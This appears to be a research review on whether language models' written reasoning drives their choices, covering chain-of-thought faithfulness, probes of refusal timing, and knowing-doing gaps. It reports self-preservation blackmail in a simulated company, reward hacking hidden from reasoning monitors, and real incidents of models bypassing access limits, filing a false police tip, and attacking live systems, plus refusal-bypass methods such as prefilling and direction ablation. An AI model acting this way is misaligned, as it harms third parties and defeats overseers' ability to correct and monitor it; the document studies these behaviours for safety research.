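*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly selected option that the model did not choose the first time. Researchers examine only the cases in which the model switches to B. If its reasoning never mentions the professor, they count that reasoning as unfaithful.

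The hint may not have caused some of those switches. Suppose a model changes its answer 9% of the time when it gets the same four-option question again without the hint. About a third of those changes, or 3% of all questions, will be to the hinted option by chance. If the model switches to the hinted option on 20% of questions when it sees the hint, chance could account for 15% of those switches, and in those cases reasoning that doesn't mention the professor is accurate.

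A more basic objection is that the hint and the reasoning can both be causes. Newell and Shanks made the same point about the people who chose the right-hand stockings and credited their quality. The professor's opinion might make a model search harder for arguments for B until it finds a persuasive one. The written argument then causes the answer, and the hint explains why the model found that argument. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that this is possible. It also warns that checking for particular words can produce the opposite error, because a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

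*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes resampling to find out where a hint has its effect. The hint might cause one badly illogical step that the model would not otherwise have taken, or it might slightly bias many sentences. It might act only early, when the model frames the question, or only late, when the model weighs the evidence.

Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with it. Researchers could keep the first five sentences of its hinted reasoning, delete the hint, and regenerate the rest many times. If the rate of B answers falls to 20%, those sentences did not pass on the hint's influence. If the rate stays near 70%, they passed on nearly all of it. Repeating the test with the cutoff after each sentence would show whether the influence arrives suddenly or builds up.

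A value signal could work the same way as a hint. A coding agent's aversion to tampering might never appear in its reasoning, yet make it more likely to write down the rule against editing tests and less likely to write excuses for breaking it. The value signal would then drive the reasoning, which would drive the choice. Checking whether the agent mentions its aversion would not reveal this influence.

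### Differences between the reasoning and the answer

The written reasoning and the final answer can also differ in what they admit. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint in each place. Three models almost always did so in their reasoning and almost never in their answers:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint in its reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in its answer |
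|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These rates are rough because they come from keyword matching, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by matching errors. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the models could not report the hint's influence. But a model may know about that influence without mentioning it, just as Bechara's players may have known more than they said when asked vague questions. A model may also have learned that users want an answer and a justification, not an account of how it reached the answer.

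In every model family tested, the reasoning was less faithful when the hint applied social pressure than when it offered a way to break the rules, such as a leaked answer. This may be because a learned tendency to agree can act without being put into words, whereas a model has to think about a leaked answer to use it. But the measurement is weakest for hints that apply social pressure. One automated judge, a Claude Sonnet model, rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while another automated method rated 82.6% as faithful. On sycophancy hints, which tempt the model to flatter the user by agreeing, the Sonnet judge's figure was 43 percentage points lower. Use of a leaked answer may also be easier for a judge to spot in the text than deference is.

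Models' explanations also omit influences that researchers did not plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found two such problems with ordinary, naturally worded questions. Models sometimes had a systematic bias that they never mentioned, and they justified whatever answer it produced. For example, a model biased towards "yes" might give reasons why the first of two rivers is longer when asked if it is, then give reasons why the second is longer when the question is reversed. Models also took plainly illogical shortcuts on hard problems. Reasoning models did better than others but still had both problems. An unstated bias towards "yes" fits only half the definition of a value signal, because it need not mark anything as good or bad.

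### Training that reached the reasoning

Training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on that reasoning, using a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

The run involved reward hacking, which means using a shortcut that scores well on a task but defeats its purpose. During training, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common in the text. The share of hacks with no mention of the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who only searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

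The figures also suggest that much of the change was in how the model wrote about its shortcuts. If there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 would be silent and 888 acknowledged. A 26% rise would bring the total to 1,260, with about 459 silent and 801 acknowledged. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but acknowledged hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while hacking words fell by 61%. The model probably still mentioned many shortcuts, but more briefly or in blander terms. This calculation treats the 26% as a rise in the number of hacks, though it measures features that tend to accompany them.

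In a similar run used for comparison, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the model's reasoning from the scorer. It is therefore unlikely that the model in the first run stopped mentioning hacking merely because it had practised it for longer.

The first run doesn't show what happened inside the model. The model may have kept working out each shortcut without writing down the steps, in which case explicit reasoning still drove the hacks. Or the shortcut may have become a learned response that no longer needed reasoning, and the pressure on the reasoning removed commentary that no longer affected the model's behavior. Researchers could ask the model afterwards, in a setting where honesty isn't penalized, whether and why it took a shortcut. A full answer would show that the model still had the knowledge, but not that it had used it when it took the shortcut.

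A model's written reasoning may become less informative even if the grader never sees it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on models trained in toy environments, found that penalising something in the final output also suppressed it in the written reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task. A model penalised for admitting in its answer that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Safety training normally scores answers, so it could unintentionally affect how models write about harm in their reasoning.

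Some models can also control their reasoning text when they need to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the test did not yet exist. If such a model's reasoning doesn't mention something, that is poor evidence that the model did not consider it.

### Working out the right move and making another

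Some models write down the right choice and then choose something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the knowing-doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They studied it in tic-tac-toe and in bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, much like the Iowa game. A model could give a correct rationale and then take the greedy action, the one with the best results so far.

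The difference between a good move and a greedy one is easiest to see with a standard rule for bandit problems. It gives each option $a$ a score:

$$U(a)=\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the option's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of choices made. The second term is a bonus for options the player knows little about. Suppose a model has pulled lever 1 sixteen times for an average of 0.6, and lever 2 four times for an average of 0.5. The scores are about 1.21 and 1.72, so under the rule the model should pull lever 2. A model with a knowing-doing gap would calculate both scores correctly and write that lever 2 is better, but still pull lever 1.

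The models' stated reasoning correctly called for exploration, but they stayed with options that had already brought rewards. This seems similar to the behaviour of the patients who understood the Iowa decks but kept choosing the bad ones. Healthy players did almost the opposite. The students in Maia and McClelland's study often knew the best decks and still tried others, probably because they were exploring.

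The gap may instead come from frequency bias, another failure that Schmied and colleagues identified, in which models favour actions that appear often in the prompt. In the example, the history lists lever 1 four times as often as lever 2, so this bias would also lead a model to choose lever 1. To distinguish frequency bias from a pull towards reward, an experimenter would need a history in which the model had mostly pulled the lever that gave the smaller reward.

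Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the models with reinforcement learning on their own rationales, which also made the models explore more. If the models could already identify the right move, they needed to get better at acting on it more than they needed new facts. The training might have taught them to follow their own conclusions, or it might have taught them to prefer neglected options. An experimenter could test this by changing the last line of a rationale to recommend the other lever. A model that has learned to follow its conclusions should follow the changed line more often than it did before training.

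Bose's conformity experiment found a similar gap, but with a different likely cause. GPT-OSS-120B conformed mainly when the prompt named the experiment. It had probably switched to the task of playing a participant, which would explain why its stated knowledge didn't determine its answer.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave models much stronger reasons to act badly. In one scenario, a model working inside a simulated company read emails suggesting that it would be shut down, and others revealing an executive's affair. It could threaten to expose the affair unless the executive kept it running. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, and models from other companies behaved similarly. Some models acknowledged that their actions were wrong before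 taking them.

In a version of its post reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the harmful actions came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". The written reasoning makes confusion unlikely, at least where a model accurately described what was wrong with its action, but it isn't enough to show that reasoning caused the blackmail. A model that wrote a plan and then carried it out may have followed the plan, or the same underlying inclination may have produced both the plan and the action.

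The comparison with the patients is weaker here than it looks. Once the patients understood the bad decks, they had nothing to gain from them, so their knowledge clearly failed to guide them. A model that blackmails an executive does have something to gain, either its own survival or the goal it was working towards. If it concludes that this gain matters more than the wrong, its reasoning did guide its action. Its judgement is bad, but a missing value signal is only one possible explanation for that.

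The model was most likely to blackmail when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, which fits an agent that reasons about consequences. But a threat might just as easily trigger a learned signal that favours desperate measures. A version of outcome devaluation would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could keep the threat and the affair but let the model learn that the executive has no influence over the shutdown, or that the affair is already public. Blackmail would then be useless, so a model that reasons about consequences should stop using it. Researchers have also steered the model's activations in the same scenario, which tests for a value signal more directly.

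Anthropic later said that Claude's blackmail threats originally came from training data, specifically internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself (Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

The statement Gulf News quotes comes from Anthropic's own investigation of the blackmail, not from an interview with the newspaper. If the explanation is right, a model in this scenario may partly be continuing a familiar story, and its admission of wrongdoing may be part of the villain's role. In that case, neither a missing aversion nor a considered decision would fully explain the blackmail.

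Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer behave this way in the original tests. This result doesn't show what changed, because the models could have learned a general aversion to coercion, a rule against it, or to recognise this well-known scenario as a test. In a follow-up, Anthropic describes newer cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. A model that had learned only to avoid blackmail could still do any of these.

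### Conduct on real websites

A model may not take the stakes in a simulation seriously, so accidents on real systems are useful evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge why the models acted as they did.

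The best-documented case involves a sensitive form. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the police tip form and claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of a suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

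Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Claude may have checked this list and reasoned that a tip was allowed. Alternatively, training on web tasks may have left it with a value signal that favours completing forms and none that marks a false witness statement as bad. The tip mentions a description that didn't exist, which suggests a simpler explanation, that Claude wrote the kind of text such forms usually receive without considering that a detective might read it. The tip's wording can't settle which explanation is right, because it shows what Claude did and not the reasoning behind it.

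To test whether Claude overlooks the effect of a misleading tip or recognizes it and submits the tip anyway, researchers could build a copy of the page and run Claude on it many times, sometimes adding that real police officers read every tip. If Claude stopped submitting tips when told this, it had probably failed to consider a fact that it could use. If it stated that the tip would mislead the police and still submitted it, there would be a real gap between what it knew and what it did.

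Anthropic ran a similar test on a more serious incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make it look less like a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was now more likely but went on attacking.

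Weakening the belief that nothing was real did not stop the attack, so that belief may not have been the only thing permitting it. However, the model may still have thought a simulation more likely, and its instructions still told it to attack. Anthropic adds that the models never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop the task, so knowledge of the danger evidently did affect some of their choices.

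Incidents like these can't show how often agents choose safely. After finding the four cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and harm, and found no others as severe. But it did not count the times a model could have done something similar and held back.

### How well the comparison with patients fits

Researchers could connect a specific brain injury to a specific failure in Damasio's patients. A language model that states the right choice but makes a different one has no such injury, and its failure may be much more general.

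Weak instruction following is the simplest alternative to a missing value signal as an explanation. A model may lose track of its conclusion before acting on it, whatever the conclusion is about. The knowing-doing gap in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe supports this explanation, because those games require little aversion to harm. Researchers could use an arbitrary rule as a control, such as telling the model to calculate two numbers and then pull the lever with the smaller one. If the model fails at this as often as it fails to make safe choices, a missing value signal isn't needed to explain the unsafe choices.

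The reasoning may also resemble deliberation but have no effect on the action. If so, editing its conclusion should leave the action unchanged. This can't be true of reasoning in general, since Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding a chain of reasoning fixed made refusals much less variable. It could still be true of particular sentences, plausibly including a stock remark that blackmail is wrong.

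The comparison with patients would be convincing if a model reliably followed arbitrary rules and acted on its conclusions in neutral tasks, but took tempting harmful actions even when those rules or conclusions were against them. Restoring a value signal should then make the model act safely without changing its knowledge. Nobody has reported this whole pattern from behaviour alone.

Mythos 5 comes closest, since it noted the greater risk but continued with an attack, like the patients studied by Rolls and colleagues who could state a new rule but kept following the old one. But the edited transcript may already have contained many of the model's own offensive steps, and models tend to continue a text the way it began. Giving Mythos 5 the same warning at the start of a new exercise would test this explanation. If it declined there but continued the attack in the old transcript, the earlier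 steps would explain the attack better than a missing aversion to harm.

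## When refusal is decided, before or during written reasoning

Refusals are easier to study than blackmail or break-ins because researchers can send a model the same request many times and find when the decision to refuse or comply is settled. This makes refusals well suited to the timing test of whether a value signal or explicit reasoning drives a choice.

Older chat models wrote no reasoning, so whatever made them refuse had to act before the first word of the answer. Qi et al. found in 2024 that these models' safety training mostly affected the first few words of an answer, so anyone who could dictate those words could often bypass it (as recounted by Ri et al. and Yamaguchi et al.). Other researchers disabled refusal in chat models by removing a single direction from their activations, a method that works less reliably on reasoning models.

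A reasoning model has time to reconsider before it answers. Two studies of whether it does so seem at first to reach opposite conclusions.

### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Their probing experiment used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past safety training, and 6,750 harmless requests that looked suspicious. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers classified it as one.

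The probe was a logistic regression, which estimated the probability of refusal from a weighted sum of 100 numbers. Those numbers were a compressed form of the model's final-layer activations at the first token of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained the probe on four fifths of the requests and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth held out each time until they had tested it on every request.

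The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on refusals and on answers, ranged from 76% to 88%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because Qwen3-8B answered 87% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones in the main test, so a rule that always predicted an answer would have been right about nine times in ten.

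When harmful and harmless requests were pooled, the control classifier that used only the first word had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the probes that used activations. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points in the request itself. These did poorly until near the end of the request, where they improved sharply, so the signal seems to form as the model finishes processing it.

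### Cutting the reasoning short

An early prediction would matter less if later reasoning often overturned it. For each request, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of reasoning and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, or left it whole. They then generated eight final answers from each fragment. If $q_m$ is the share of refusals among the answers that follow fragment $m$, the continuation variance is

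$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[4\,q_m(1-q_m)\big]$$

The factor of 4 scales the result to between 0 and 1. Eight identical outcomes give 0, a seven-to-one split gives about 0.44, and an even split gives 1. If each answer were a fair coin toss, the result for eight answers would average 0.875.

The continuation variance was below 0.2 in every model at the 20% cut, and it fell further as the fragments grew longer. With an average that low, more than half of the fragments must have led to eight identical outcomes. Ri and colleagues conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in the direction the opening set.

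This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurement. Cutting the reasoning short makes the model answer at once, so a low variance shows that the model would answer consistently if it stopped there, but not what it would do after more reasoning. The model might refuse all eight times when cut off and comply all eight times after the complete chain, and the variance would be zero in both cases. In most of the models, allowing more of the reasoning tended to raise compliance, so the reasoning does change some outcomes. Forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made little further difference.

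Another comparison, by Ri and colleagues, avoids the problem of forced stops. They generated 32 answers to each request with reasoning switched off and another 32 with it on, then labelled the request by the majority outcome in each mode. Depending on the model and the set of requests, 70 to 97% of requests had the same label in both modes. This is evidence that reasoning often isn't needed for the outcome, but majority labels can hide large changes in how often a model refuses. A request that goes from 17 refusals in 32 to 31 in 32 keeps its label. A model that answers nearly everything will also keep most labels, whatever its reasoning contributes.

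Reasoning made Qwen, Olmo and Phi more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B less willing to answer either. This suggests that reasoning mainly changed how willing these models were to answer requests in general. If they had used it to work out which requests were dangerous, they should have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues also looked at places where the written reasoning switches between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Three large language models labelled each sentence as leaning one way, leaning the other, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one switch. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. In 71 to 92% of cases the switch had no statistically significant effect, often because at least 95%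 of the answers already went one way. But when a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the words implied 87 to 98% of the time. Apparent deliberation in these models therefore usually has no detectable effect on the outcome, but the exceptions look like real deliberation.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared complete chains, using five chains per request and five answers per chain, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They used 1,946 requests from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline requests for this comparison. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a request and across answers that follow the same chain.

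| Model | Average compliance score | Spread across all answers to a request | Spread within one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the spread in the two DeepSeek models and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B.

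But some of the reduction is a statistical artefact. Suppose a model gives five responses from each of five chains, refusing 24 times and answering the request once by chance. The standard deviation across all 25 responses is about 0.20. It is 0.40 within the chain that contains the odd response and zero within the other four, for an average of 0.08. The spread falls by more than half even though the chains made no difference. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

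The artefact is too small to explain the fifteenfold fall in GPT-OSS-20B. It also can't explain a group of requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues identified, in which some chains almost always led to one outcome and others almost always led to the opposite. If chains had no influence, the probability of five unanimous chains splitting three to two on any given request would be below one in a million. At least 32 requests fit this pattern in each of the two models that the researchers examined more closely, so the chain clearly determines the outcome for some requests.

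Results are harder to interpret when every chain leads to the same outcome, because the model may have decided either before or during its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could decide during its reasoning every time and still always reach the same conclusion.

### How both results can hold

The two studies share two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so differences between models can't fully explain why their conclusions differ. A hypothetical model shows how both sets of results can be correct. Out of 100 requests, it always refuses 45 and always answers 35. For the other 20, half of the reasoning chains lead to refusal and half to an answer, and each chain fully determines the outcome.

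The chain of thought decides all 20 split cases, but someone who knows only how the model usually treats each request will still predict all 80 consistent cases and half of the split ones correctly, or 90 out of 100. A probe that could tell the three groups apart from the request alone would have an AUROC of 0.98, higher than any that Ri and colleagues found.

The same model would also reproduce Yamaguchi and colleagues' result. The standard deviation is 0.5 for each split request and zero for the others, so the average is 0.10, close to the figure for Qwen3-8B. Once the chain of thought is fixed, the average falls to zero.

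The formula for continuation variance shows why the two results don't conflict. If $\bar q$ is a request's overall refusal rate, then

$$4\bar q(1-\bar q)=\mathbb{E}_m\big[4q_m(1-q_m)\big]+4\,\mathrm{Var}_m(q_m)$$

The left side is the total variation in outcomes. The first term on the right is the continuation variance, the variation that remains after fixing a chain. The second is the variation between chains. For a split request in the example, the total is 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. Continuation variance would therefore be low if chains decided the outcome.

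Before the first token of reasoning, every run of the same request has the same activations, so any probe of the request must give every run the same prediction. If the model refuses in some runs and complies in others, the probe can't predict which runs will refuse, because only the random choice of tokens during reasoning makes them differ.

Split requests may be a minority, but they matter for safety because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If half of a request's reasoning chains lead to an answer, five attempts will produce at least one answer 97% of the time.

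### How much the opening sentence decides

To find where in a chain the outcome forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 split requests for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model could keep reasoning after each cut, so this tests later reasoning better than the forced answers in the continuation-variance experiment.

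In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared early, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B it declined gradually over the whole chain.

The influential openings in the distilled model follow a pattern beyond the identity-theft example. In the six requests for which Yamaguchi and colleagues list openings, every opening that mentioned a user, or someone asking, led to an average compliance score of 0.11 or less. Openings that treated the task as the model's own led to scores between 0.18 and 0.99. The same openings produced broadly similar results in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same teacher model. Both models may have learned the association from their teacher, but nobody tested the teacher.

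This pattern is hard to classify as either a value signal or explicit reasoning. The distilled model may have learned two styles of writing, one for dealing with users and one for solving problems, with refusals mainly in the first. This seems more likely than that one opening leaves out a fact the model needs. A model applying a rule about harmful requests does need to notice that a stranger is asking for help with a crime, but both openings describe the same request, and a model that reasoned well would recover that fact a few sentences later.

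GPT-OSS-20B may differ because its developers trained it to reason over written safety policies, a method called deliberative alignment. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also larger, and each model had its own set of split requests. The examples from the distilled model were plainly harmful, while those from GPT-OSS-20B were mostly borderline, such as a persuasive post on a contested political question. Borderline requests give a model more to reason about, so they may partly explain the gradual pattern.

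Ri and colleagues tested a method that starts every chain of thought with a five-word sentence about thinking of safety first. Olmo's compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 49%. The first sentence can therefore change many outcomes, including some that a probe could have predicted beforehand. This looks more like a general shift toward refusing than better reasoning about each case, because the model did not get better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones.

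### A refusal signal that collapses at the end

An early signal in favour of refusal doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples and applied it to every token of several models' reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose and stayed high for most of the reasoning, at about the level seen in related models with better records. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which form the fixed marker that closes the reasoning, and the models went on to give harmful answers. In models with better safety records, the score dropped little or not at all.

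Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses. But their probe may have detected harmful topics instead. Its training examples contrasted harmful requests that were refused with ordinary requests that were answered, so a probe that detected only harmful topics would have passed the same test. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite research showing that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The models may therefore have recognised the harm throughout but lacked the signal that should have turned recognition into refusal.

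This would resemble the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose from them. But the comparison depends on whether the probe measured refusal or harmfulness. Researchers could test this by training the probe only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered. If its score then stayed low throughout the reasoning of the models that answered, the high scores in the original experiment probably reflected harmfulness.

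Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Switching off 3% of them reduced the success rate of harmful requests to below 10%. This shows that these heads affect behaviour, but the success rate would also fall if switching them off made a model refuse everything. The result would be more convincing alongside a test on harmless requests.

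The reasoning itself contributed to the drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Ri and colleagues similarly found that reasoning made three of their four models more compliant. In such models, a quick reaction to the request may be safer than an answer given after reasoning.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a related failure to recover, based on harmfulness scores for the reasoning and answers of four models. The reasoning was rarely harmful, but when it was, the answer tended to become more harmful as well. The harmful reasoning might cause the harmful answer, or an especially persuasive request might cause both.

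### What early readability proves

These probes don't show that the early signal causes the outcome. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested for causation in a simpler decision, whether to call a tool or reply directly. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the decision before any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 on two benchmarks. The researchers then steered the models using the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before direct replies.

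At the strongest setting, this steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated decision reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a children's song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it reasoned that the volume control was the right tool and set the volume to 100.

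Esakkiraja and colleagues describe such reasoning as rationalisation, since it defends a choice that the steering had imposed. But the reasoning may also have helped to produce the choice, because the steering had a larger effect when reasoning was on. On one benchmark, the strongest steering made Qwen call a tool it would not otherwise have called in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. Part of this gap may have arisen because longer outputs gave the steering more tokens to act on. The researchers applied the steering throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so the experiment shows that the direction affects the choice, but not that the direction's state before the first token settles it.

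A probe can also succeed by detecting which words the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined puzzles in which a model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

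When Han and colleagues used another model, a different kind of probe and multiple-choice questions, the final answer was instead easier to read than the next candidate. An answer probe can therefore detect an upcoming word or an upcoming decision, depending on the setting.

The same ambiguity could affect the refusal probe. At the first token of reasoning, the activations may already favour an opening such as "someone is asking me", and that opening makes refusal likely. The probe would then predict refusal correctly by detecting which opening is likely, even though a different opening would have changed the outcome. The first-word control doesn't rule this out, because its classifier used only the word the model had already written.

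Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking requests that the probe confidently predicts the model will refuse and making the model begin with an opening it normally uses when it goes on to answer. If the model still refused, the early signal would reflect more than the choice of opening. If it answered, the prediction would have depended on the opening, and a monitor based on the probe would be easy to fool.

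An early signal is also weaker in some models. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied models given further training on reasoning but not on safety. They measured a probe's F1 score, which combines the share of safe answers it finds with the share of its safe predictions that are correct. On one benchmark, the score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, while guessing scored about 27. So roughly half of the final improvement over guessing was available before reasoning began.

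These scores can't be compared directly with AUROC, and the models differ in several ways, but the steady rise is still evidence that reasoning models don't all decide early. Chan and colleagues also found that the activations predicted safety better than people or GPT-4.1 did from reading the text. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave instructions anyway.

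### Easy requests and larger models

Perhaps refusals are predictable early because most requests are easy. Deciding not to help with fraud, for example, doesn't take a long argument. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used quiz questions to test the effect of difficulty in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the final answer and separately asked another language model whether the text had reached an answer.

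On questions that mostly required recall, the probe identified the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved along with that of predictions from the text. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between the two rates of improvement, where zero means that the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty had a clear but smaller effect.

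If refusals work the same way, models should settle obvious requests early and reason about borderline ones. The gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in GPT-OSS-20B fits this. The results of Ri and colleagues fit less well, because the study deliberately used disguised attacks and harmless requests that looked dangerous. But a request that is hard for a person to judge may not be hard for the model. A good disguise might lead a model to answer every time, which would be wrong but easy to predict.

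A direct test would group requests by how often people disagree about whether a model should answer them, then measure the early probe's accuracy in each group. If the probe were as accurate on the most disputed requests as on the obvious ones, easy requests couldn't explain its success.

Even on hard problems, models often reach their final answer well before they stop reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that, across several difficult benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning on average came after the last change of answer. The later reasoning can still be useful as a check, like going back over a sum, because it could have changed the answer if it had turned up a mistake.

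In larger models, more answers are probably determined early. Boppana and colleagues used a probe to read answers to recall questions in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and could do so earlier in larger models. The probe's accuracy started near chance on the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but was high almost from the beginning on the full model. Larger models probably store more knowledge and so need less reasoning to answer. If so, a larger model should also need less reasoning to recognise a familiar kind of harmful request.

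There is little direct evidence about refusal at that scale. Ri and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of their main Qwen model. As in the smaller models, its activations separated refused from answered requests well at the start and end of the reasoning, but less well in the middle. That extends the pattern to a medium-sized model, but today's leading agents are far more capable and have had much heavier safety training.

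### Decisions in long tasks

Refusal experiments give the model everything it needs to know in the first message, but an agent often learns the decisive fact much later. For example, a coding agent may discover after 40 steps that a test contradicts the specification, and no signal at the start of the task can reflect that discovery. A probe at the first token might still predict that the agent will cheat, because some agents cheat more than others and some tasks make cheating more likely. But the probe would be predicting a tendency, and the agent would still have to decide what to do when it found the contradiction.

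The blackmail scenario is closer to this situation, because the model has to find the affair in its emails and see how to use it. *Thought Branches* applies resampling to 20 reasoning chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model write the rest of the chain 100 times. Models often restated the missing idea later, so the researchers kept removing it until it no longer reappeared, then measured how much the outcome had changed.

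Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and losing them had almost no effect. Sentences that planned what to do had the largest effect, so the plan seems to have contributed much more than the stated motive. A value signal that favours survival could still make the model more likely to write the plan, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves such a signal in place.

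Later reasoning could also stop the blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested other options at influential points in the model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect, possibly because they didn't fit the model's own line of thought. When the researchers sampled sentences with the same meaning from the model itself, some kinds eliminated blackmail in some cases.

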